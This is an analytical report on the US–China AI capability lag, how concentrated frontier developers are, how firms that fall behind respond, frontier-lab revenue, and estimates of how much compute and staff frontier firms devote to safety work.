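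K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, which implies a lag of only five to seven weeks. On the ECI, scaling01 used the first available results to estimate a score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months in the table. This lag is sensitive to the other models' scores. On Epoch AI's scores of 1 September, 155.5 falls between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lag becomes 5.3 to 7.1 months, although refitting the index would also change K3's score.

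The gap was much larger on cyber skills. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in an average of 20. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

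The institutes did not convert these results to months, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulation also capped each run at 100 million tokens (units of text that a model processes), which may have hurt K3, because scaling01 reports that K3 reasons less efficiently than US models. But the differences are so large that the cap probably doesn't explain all of them.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) uses K3 to show how fast a lead can shrink. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and K3 appeared ten weeks later. But K3 was still well behind in cyber, so its success on general benchmarks doesn't contradict his estimate.

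Extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in March 2027, a lag of 11 months (90% band roughly 9 to 14). This forecast lag is about twice K3's backward-looking lag, but it is only a rough guide because it relies on an unofficial ECI score for Mythos Preview and assumes a steady trend.

### How followers keep up with less compute

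Chinese firms stay this close with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

We can calculate roughly how long a lag such a difference should cause. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, and that effective compute (physical compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows by a factor of G a year for both. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

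lag in years = ln k / ln G

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the US has 16 times as much training compute as China and that this alone would give it a 13-month lead. This implies that G is about 13. The institute puts the actual lead at around 6.5 months, which at the same G corresponds to a fourfold compute advantage. Followers therefore seem to make up the remaining factor of about four in some other way.

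ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar lag of six to seven months, which would be 13 to 14 if China could not follow the US so closely. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also gives a lag of six and a half months and a 16-fold compute gap. These figures probably come from the same estimate, so they add little independent support. Heffernan's account attributes the whole saving to training on rivals' outputs, while ChinaTalk attributes it to all the advantages of following closely, which it calls "drafting", as in cycling. ChinaTalk's reading is safer because the calculation can't separate one advantage from another.

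The best evidence that published methods help followers catch up is how quickly imitations follow a breakthrough. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. In biology, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, despite limited public information. Just knowing that something works can persuade rivals to invest in it.

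Copying still takes time. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, on top of the time needed to work out the method. If that is right, K3's lag of five to seven weeks on the Artificial Analysis index is too short for Moonshot to have copied Fable 5 after its release. Moonshot must have been working in parallel or copying earlier models, or else the index understates the gap. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models.

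**Staff moves.** Researchers take knowledge with them when they change firms, and some have left OpenAI for smaller firms such as Mistral AI. But others move from smaller firms to the leaders, which pay more. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living. This channel has the weakest evidence, and nobody seems to have measured how many months of catch-up come from staff moves.

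**Training on a rival's outputs.** A follower can ask a stronger model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is usually called distillation. This clearly works on a small scale. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 29%. Around 4 billion tokens of output are enough for this kind of training, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. That agrees with the factor of four above, though both numbers are rough.

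Sources disagree about how much Chinese firms gain from distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes how close these firms are to US ones to talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of US models. It calls for tighter rules, which would benefit Anthropic. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation made at most a fairly small contribution to K3. To develop strong reasoning, a model must also learn from its own trial and error, which a rival's answers can't fully replace. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor cyber results. This is plausible because US firms restrict risky cyber requests in their public models, which leaves followers less to copy.

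Distillation also makes the lag depend on when leaders release their models. ChinaTalk argues that if US firms held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese firms would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from. Their lag behind the best internal US models might then stay the same or grow.

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.6 in February 2025 after an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations of training. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 141.8 three months later after 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth as many. These totals exclude experiments and any compute a rival used to produce data that the follower then used.

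Leaders benefit from the same savings, as prices show. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model of similar overall capability, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. V4 Pro was much cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5, a flagship model of similar ability on UK AISI's cyber tests, at $0.28 per task against $12.50. Falling costs keep followers near the frontier, but they don't close a compute gap by themselves.

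A follower needs more compute or ideas of its own to overtake the leaders rather than just match them. DeepSeek has developed influential training methods, but Epoch AI doubts that firms with little compute will innovate faster than those with more, partly because testing ideas takes so much compute. The top US firms often overtake one another, but no Chinese firm led the ECI in the period the table of leaders covers.

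### Is the lag shrinking?

Followers' lag seems roughly stable, though different measures have moved in conflicting directions. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and the gap in points rose from about 7 to 8. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 appeared, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks.

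In cyber skills, by contrast, the lag shrank. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. It also warned that this is weak evidence of how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October may be an early sign that the lag is growing again, but it comes from different tests.

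Headlines about a closing gap usually rely on percentages of a score. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculations that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Such figures can fall while the lag stays the same. Suppose a leader's score on a test out of 100 goes from 80 to 90 to 95, and a follower is always one step behind. The gap falls from 11% to 5%, but the follower is no closer in time. Similarly, when open models appeared closer than ever on the Artificial Analysis index, Interconnects suspected that the index had become less representative of the frontier.

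Forecasts mostly point to a longer lag. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in November that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, and quotes Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that it may be widening. However, Chinese firms could narrow it by smuggling or renting more chips and, in the longer run, by making better ones at home.

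## Which firms are at the frontier, and do those that fall behind give up?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three firms that have held the top ECI score, were all within about six months of the top score at the end of 2024, at the end of 2025 and in June 2026. The group of firms just behind them has changed much more. Several start-ups that fell behind stopped training large models, but Meta, which can pay for training with its advertising revenue, nearly doubled its capital spending in the year it fell furthest behind.

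### How many firms count

The strictest cut-off counts only firms whose models held the record during the year. A looser one counts any firm whose best released model at least matches the record from six months earlier. The table applies both to Epoch AI's July 2026 scores, along with cut-offs of three and nine months.

| Date | Held the record that year | Within six months | Number within three months | Number within nine months |
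|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Microsoft, xAI | 1 | 9 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI, Google | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 2 | 7 |
| End of June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 2 | 8 |

(Anthropic's place in the 2026 record column does not depend on the close call between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Globaia credits the latest record, in November 2026, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.)

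In June 2026, the frontier had two firms with a three-month cut-off, three with a six-month cut-off and eight with a nine-month cut-off. Both a two-player race model and an eight-player one can fit these data. OpenAI is on every list of frontier firms, and no firm other than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic met the three-month cut-off on any of the four dates.

The six-month list for June 2026 is also uncertain. Google met the threshold by 0.4 points, while Meta missed it by less than 0.2 and xAI by 0.5. The error bands for these models are more than 10 points wide, so the correct number of firms could easily be two or five.

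Six firms were at the frontier at the end of 2024 partly because the bar was low. The record rose by only about 4 points between March 2023 and June 2024, which gave followers over a year to approach it. OpenAI's reasoning models then raised it by almost 13 points in six months. Microsoft qualified with Phi-4, a small model that scored 2 points higher than Meta's Llama 3.1-405B with about a fortieth of the training compute. This was impressive engineering, but it didn't make Microsoft a rival for the lead.

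The count also depends on when we measure, because a firm can be close to the record on the day it releases a model and drop off the list before the end of the year. Nine firms released a model that was within six months of the record on its release day in 2024, six did in 2025, and seven did in the first half of 2026. Those seven are the usual three plus Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai, although Z.ai qualifies by only 0.2 points.

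Google's place also depends on which index is used. On 5 August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) put Meta and xAI (listed as SpaceXAI) joint third among US developers on the Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google ranked fifth at best in that group. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, 3 points above Meta and xAI, which put the Chinese firm third overall.

### Many developers, two countries

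Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each participant's percentage share of a market and adds the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same value. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this index to every layer of the AI supply chain. The index for developers of frontier models was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to around 20 firms with equal shares. Akimitsu also grouped the same kind of data by the developers' countries, and that index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares.

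These figures are consistent. Suppose two countries have ten developers each, and every developer releases 5% of the models. The index is then 20 × 5² = 500 for developers but 2 × 50² = 5,000 for countries. Grouping firms by country can only raise the index, and the increase is largest when a few countries contain many firms with similar shares. Akimitsu's sample for 2025 roughly fits this pattern, with Chinese developers releasing 79 of the 164 models and American developers 68.

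The 2026 figure for countries is weak, however, because it rests on only 23 models released up to July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. An index of 5,539 with 23 models implies that one country released 16, another 6 and a third 1. If three of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would have been about 4,750. The 2025 counts give an index between 4,000 and 4,200, so concentration by country had clearly risen since 2023, but the size of the jump from 2025 to 2026 is uncertain.

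The low index for developers has a different problem, which is that it gives every release in the sample the same weight, whether or not the model came close to the record. More than 100 models a year are too many for all of them to be at the frontier in any sense that matters for a race. If we instead use each firm's share of the days with the top ECI score (80% for OpenAI, 17% for Anthropic and 3% for Google), the index is about 6,700, equivalent to 1.5 firms.

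Akimitsu also estimated the concentration of usage from traffic shares on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In July 2026, every provider had less than a fifth of the traffic, and the index was 1,149. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity and US developers for 33%. But OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and its users are presumably the most willing to switch to a cheaper model. These data, which Akimitsu describes as a snapshot of one platform, are therefore poor evidence about the whole market.

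Concentration is much higher further up the supply chain. Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, and that TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging these chips need. The shortage of chips helps explain why so few firms reach the frontier, since a newcomer has to outbid rich rivals for them or wait longer than they do. It doesn't explain which firms succeed, because most leading developers depend on the same few suppliers.

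The number of players in a race model depends on whether they are governments or companies. Two is reasonable for governments, but a model with two companies leaves out several that have been close enough to overtake the leader, as Google did.

### How newcomers got close

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 was within a point of the ECI record. The firm achieved this by using a huge amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 17 times as many as GPT-4. Its estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, but that figure is speculative.

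DeepSeek reached a similar level at about the same time with far less compute. R1 took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of Grok 3's total, and scored 139.7 to Grok 3's 139.1. The comparison favors DeepSeek because R1 is a reasoning model and the tested version of Grok 3 was not. Even so, a newcomer could get near the frontier in early 2025 with much less compute than xAI used.

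Staying near the frontier has been harder. DeepSeek's R1 was 3 points below the record when it was released in January 2025. V3.2 was 7 points below in December, and V4 Pro was almost 12 points below in April 2026. By June, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all had models that scored higher than V4 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had the highest score of any Chinese model on the July list, and Alibaba had not released its weights.

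The best Chinese model has stayed within several months of the frontier, but it has come from different firms. DeepSeek led at the end of both 2024 and 2025, Alibaba in June 2026, and Moonshot after Kimi K3 came out in July. A country's lag can therefore stay steady while its leading firm changes often, and a race model that treats "the follower" as one player leaves out these changes.

### Start-ups that larger firms absorbed

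In 2024, three well-funded American start-ups left the race in almost the same way. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in March, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Amazon hired Adept's founders and part of its team in June. Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had founded Character.AI, in August. In each case the larger firm also licensed the start-up's technology, and the start-up carried on as a smaller business that no longer tried to build leading general-purpose models.

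It is hard to tell how far behind these firms were. Inflection said shortly before the deal that its latest model approached GPT-4's performance, but Epoch AI's list includes only an earlier Inflection model, without a score, and no models from Adept or Character.AI. Adept said that continuing to build its own large models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money, which suggests that cost mattered at least as much as the gap in capability.

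Many researchers from the firms that exited stayed in the race. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models, and Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. When a race model removes a player that gives up, it should arguably also make one of the remaining players stronger.

Databricks, Stability AI, Baichuan and 01.AI all have models from 2023 or 2024 on Epoch AI's list but none from later years. This is only weak evidence that they gave up, since a firm can keep releasing models that Epoch AI does not test. The evidence is stronger for 01.AI, because its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in early 2025 that the company would stop training the very largest models.

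### Meta's fall and return

Meta's position has changed more than that of any other large firm. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B was 1 point below the ECI record and about a month behind. In April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points below and almost seven months behind. Critics accused Meta of manipulating Llama 4's test results, and a Meta executive publicly denied that the company had trained on test sets.

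Meta then reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. The new unit's first major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, 3 points below the record and about four months behind. Fortune (2026) reported that it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 92.7% to 94.3% for its main rivals, but beat them all on a hard test of medical questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it weaker on realistic work tasks, where it trailed GPT-5.4 by about 250 rating points but beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 100.

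Muse Spark was also Meta's first frontier model without open weights. Meta had been the most prominent American firm to release the weights of its best models, so it came back with a different strategy as well as a better model.

Meta's Muse Spark scored 43 on the Intelligence Index in April, version 1.1 scored 51 in July and version 1.2 scored 54 in August. In July, Fortune (2026) noted that Meta still trailed the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard. By 2 September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported that Meta had reached the frontier. The strongest version of 1.3, which only Meta's partners could use, scored 62, behind just two Anthropic models. The public version scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Part of the rise since August came from a change in the index, which had raised version 1.2's score from 54 to 57. On the new scale,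 Meta still gained 4 to 5 points in a month.

### Do laggards cut back?

In some race models, a firm that falls far enough behind stops trying because it no longer expects to win. Meta instead increased its reported capital spending by 84%, from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025, the year of Llama 4's poor results. It planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 amount.

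Falling behind didn't make Meta cut its spending, but these figures don't show that it made Meta spend more. In January 2025, three months before Llama 4 came out, Meta announced a plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, so most of the increase can't have been a response to Llama 4. Rivals that were doing better also increased their spending a lot. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital spending by about three-quarters in 2025. Meta also uses its data centres for advertising and for choosing what people see on Facebook and Instagram, so part of the spending would have made sense without a race.

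Meta's hiring of Wang and its reorganisation are better evidence of a response, since both came after Llama 4. However, the cost of each is hard to isolate, and no public figure separates Meta's spending on frontier models from its other spending.

Like Meta, Google and Anthropic kept competing after they fell behind. At the end of 2023, Google's highest-scoring model was 9 points below GPT-4, and Anthropic's was 5 points below. Both firms later took the record. If every firm gave up once it fell half a year behind, both would have quit before GPT-4 lost the lead.

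Some firms did give up after falling behind, including Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI. The obvious difference is that Google and Meta could pay for several years of training from profitable businesses, whereas these start-ups had to persuade investors to fund each new and more expensive model. Anthropic had no such business either, but it raised the money from investors, including Google and Amazon.

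In May 2025, Mistral AI's Medium 3 was 12 points below the record, almost the same gap that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a month earlier. By April 2026, Meta had cut its gap to 3 points. Mistral kept releasing models, but none after June 2025 has a score on Epoch AI's July list. It seems to have neither caught up nor given up. Two firms are too few to prove it, but the difference fits the idea that a firm's response to falling behind depends more on its resources than on the size of the gap.

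Firms with enough money can also buy a share in a leader. Amazon's Nova Pro was about 13 points below the record in December 2024, but Amazon was by then a major investor in Anthropic. Microsoft had a similar stake in OpenAI, and Google invested in Anthropic while competing with it. A firm that has invested in a rival gains something even if that rival wins, so it has less reason to do whatever it takes to win. A count of frontier firms leaves out these investments and treats every firm as independent.

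All of this evidence has a serious selection problem. Firms that return to the frontier get attention and benchmark scores, while those that scale back disappear from the data. Private firms also publish little about their spending, so a partial cut would be hard to see. The safest conclusion is that large firms with other income have not dropped out after falling six months to a year behind, while several start-ups without such income have.

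### Revenue before any finish line

Frontier firms can earn revenue before the race ends. The usual measure of their current revenue is the annualised run rate, which scales up revenue from a recent period, often one month, to a full year.

*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. By 13 August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026). At the end of September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) put it at nearly $70 billion. That figure is uncertain because it came from unnamed sources and implies extremely fast growth in six or seven weeks.

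Anthropic put its annual revenue run rate at $14 billion in February 2026. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that the run rate was above $65 billion by the end of July, which is equivalent to more than $5 billion in revenue a month (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

The comparison between the two firms is rough, because run rates can overstate a year's revenue if a good month doesn't last, and firms may count sales through cloud partners differently. Run rates also measure revenue, not profit, and these models cost a great deal to train and run. But even if any of these figures were off by a third, revenue during the race would still be tens of billions of dollars a year.

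This income changes the decision to stay in a race. Suppose that staying costs a firm c a year, that it earns r a year from its current models, and that its chance of eventually winning is worth w a year to it. It should stay if r + w is greater than c. If the only prize is at the finish, r is zero, and a firm whose chance of winning collapses should leave. If r is large, it can be worth staying even with almost no chance of finishing first. (A firm that could keep earning r for a while without training new models would have less reason to pay c, but the speed at which models fall behind suggests that this income would not last long.)

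The leading firm also doesn't get all the revenue. Anthropic has held the top ECI score for far less time than OpenAI, but its reported run rate at the end of July was higher than OpenAI's reported run rate two weeks later. Customers' choices evidently depend on things that a single capability score doesn't measure, such as reliability at coding, price or existing contracts. In terms of the generic race model, r depends on more than rank, and the second-place firm can earn about as much as the leader. It is much less clear how much a firm six months behind earns, because Meta, Google and xAI's parent company do not publish comparable figures for their AI models alone.

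## How much do frontier firms spend on safety?

No frontier firm appears to publish an audited figure for the share of its money, compute or staff that goes to making its AI safe. Anthropic came closest in September 2026, when it estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Most other estimates are lower, but they all depend heavily on what counts as safety.

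### What counts as safety

Compute, staff, money and publications can each give a rough estimate of how much of a firm's effort goes to safety. Compute measures the chip time used for safety research, testing and monitoring. Staff counts capture research that needs people more than chips, but leave out the compute those people use. Money would cover both, but firms don't report safety spending separately. Publication counts show what share of a firm's papers concern safety, but leave out unpublished work.

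Each measure of safety spending can use a narrow or a broad definition of safety. The narrow one covers work whose main purpose is to prevent serious harm from AI, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and alignment research, which studies how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. A broader definition adds filters against misuse, security, privacy and reliability. The broadest adds alignment training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists this method among the firm's techniques for aligning AI, but the method also makes a chatbot more useful and easier to sell.

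The choice of definition can change the result several times over. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that firms regularly disclose how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the figures. In their invented example, a firm uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that watch for misuse. Another 21% serves customers and 7% sits idle. Suppose that all of the "other research" is safety research, and that a fifth of the capabilities research is really alignment training. The same firm then has these safety shares:

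| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 4% | 6% |
| Plus misuse classifiers | 8% | 6% (classifiers are not research) |
| Plus alignment training | 21% | 25% |

The firm could truthfully report anything from 4% to 25% without changing how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen would choose the low end, because they count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's rule seems slightly looser. Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so work that mainly advances safety presumably counts as safety work.

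### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the public should be able to track, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the sample behind the 6% estimate to 13–20 July.

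News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as the share of research carried out by AI that went to safety. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven research, which would not be a measure of safety. Soni's reading is probably right, since two other outlets share it, but the 12% is less reliable than the 6%.

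The 6% figure comes from one week at one firm, which classified its own work. Anthropic calls it conservative and, according to Business Today, adds that some safety research relies more on people than on compute. But the figure excludes compute used to serve customers, so the same safety research would be a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. A firm could also count the compute for monitoring AI agents either as safety or as a normal part of using them. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and it screened every action before the agents took it.

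Still, this is the best figure available, and it is close to the 5% that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes in a model of how a lab divides its compute. Better figures may follow, because Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

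This promise was much smaller than 20% of OpenAI's compute, because it referred to a fixed amount while the total kept growing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole. Suppose a firm's compute triples every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute did in 2025. Over four years, the firm uses 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times as much compute as in the first year. If it sets aside 20% of its original capacity in each of the four years, safety gets 0.8 of those 40 units, or 2% of the total. If the 20% is instead a single allotment spread over the period, at 5% a year, safety gets 0.5%. (Both figures would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

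OpenAI apparently never told the team which of these it meant. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the pledge could even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker report that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

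OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that its 20% compute commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still upholding it. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute." But the announcement reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence and described work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT as additional. Counting ordinary product safety towards the 20% would therefore require a very loose reading of the promise.

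The four years also don't end until July 2027. The reporting is strong evidence that the Superalignment team got little compute, although Kahn's sources were anonymous. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, and OpenAI has not published the accounts that could show whether it did.

### Counting people

The broadest staff count comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported the results in March 2026.

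Glass.ai tried to be generous by looking for safety work among people with vague job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low, but none gave its own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

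The safety share also depends on which employees are in the denominator. The 11,000 presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and if only half are researchers or engineers, the safety share of technical staff is nearly 7%. Reorganisations can also change the count. OpenAI folded its superalignment researchers into its wider research division in 2024, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. A researcher who changes department may no longer appear in a search for safety staff, even while doing the same work as before.

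Anthropic has reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The blogger thezvi puts the firm's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted would be 2.2% of that, although the firm was probably smaller at the time of the count. Adding the 150 engineers brings the share to 5.1%, so a firm can more than double its safety staff on paper without assigning anyone new to alignment. There is a good case for counting security work as safety, because a stolen model has none of its developer's safeguards, but a much weaker case for counting the reliability work that keeps a service online.

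### Following the money

Anthropic's preparations to go public have produced the most detailed accounts of its finances so far. According to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the firm had $12.65 billion of operating expenses in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute. About 80 of the 261 pages in its draft prospectus dealt with risks. But The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes that Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it had spent on safety research.

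Combining these accounts with the compute figure gives a rough estimate. If 6% of Anthropic's entire 2025 compute bill had gone to safety, the amount would have been about $440 million, or 3.5% of operating expenses. Adding 119 safety staff at an assumed cost of $1 million each would raise the share to 4.4%.

The estimate for the first half of 2026 is similar. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs, $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $693 million, which implies total costs of about $17 billion. If 6% of the compute and infrastructure costs went to safety, that would be 3.2% of total costs, before adding safety salaries. These estimates are probably too high for compute, since the 6% applied only to research, but too low if Anthropic has many more safety staff than Glass.ai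 found.

### Why papers and grades say little about spending

The safety share of a firm's papers mostly reflects what the firm chooses to publish. Firms have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret, and fewer reasons to hide safety research that rivals can't use to overtake them. If a firm stops publishing capabilities papers, the safety share of its papers rises even if its safety work hasn't changed.

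Output is also a poor guide to resources. The Superalignment team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one in December 2023, although Kahn's sources said a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. According to Mint, one person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page "constitution," which sets out moral guidelines for Claude.

Graded assessments are a different kind of measure. The best known is the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades firms in six areas. Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian news report, describes an edition in which Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI came second with a C. Only those two firms and Google DeepMind reported any tests for high-risk capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism.

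These grades can't be converted into a safety share. OpenAI beat Anthropic in one area partly because it had published a whistleblowing policy, which costs very little, as does publishing a safety framework. But the ranking suggests that Anthropic takes safety more seriously than most of its rivals. If so, its 6% is more likely to be above the typical share than below it.

### Too little, or undercounted?

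The main argument that firms spend too little on safety is that catastrophe is a common hazard. A firm pays the full cost of its safety work but everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk, so a firm that looks only at its own profits will do less than would be best for the world. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. The Superalignment team's rejected requests also suggest that OpenAI left useful safety research undone.

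The right share is much harder to determine. In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) points out that safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and asks AI firms to commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the ECI. That is 36 points above GPT-6 Astra's score at launch, or about two and a half years away at the current rate of progress.

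The nuclear comparison mixes definitions, which weakens it. A nuclear plant's safety spending goes toward equipment that keeps the plant working as intended, which is closer to the broad definition of AI safety than the narrow one. Under the broad definition, the firm in the example above already spends 21% to 25%. Nuclear engineers also know much better which failures they need to prevent, so they can more easily judge what the money buys.

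Firms may spend more on safety than the figures show, because customers want safe products too. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relays Dario Amodei's view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, much of the work that makes Claude commercially successful also reduces risk. In response to Glass.ai's staff count, Anthropic similarly said that safety is part of all its key teams' work.

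This is a good reason to think the narrow figures leave out some useful work, but it applies mainly to failures that customers notice, such as a coding assistant that ignores instructions, because customers reward firms for fixing them. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a model that behaves well in every test but causes harm later.

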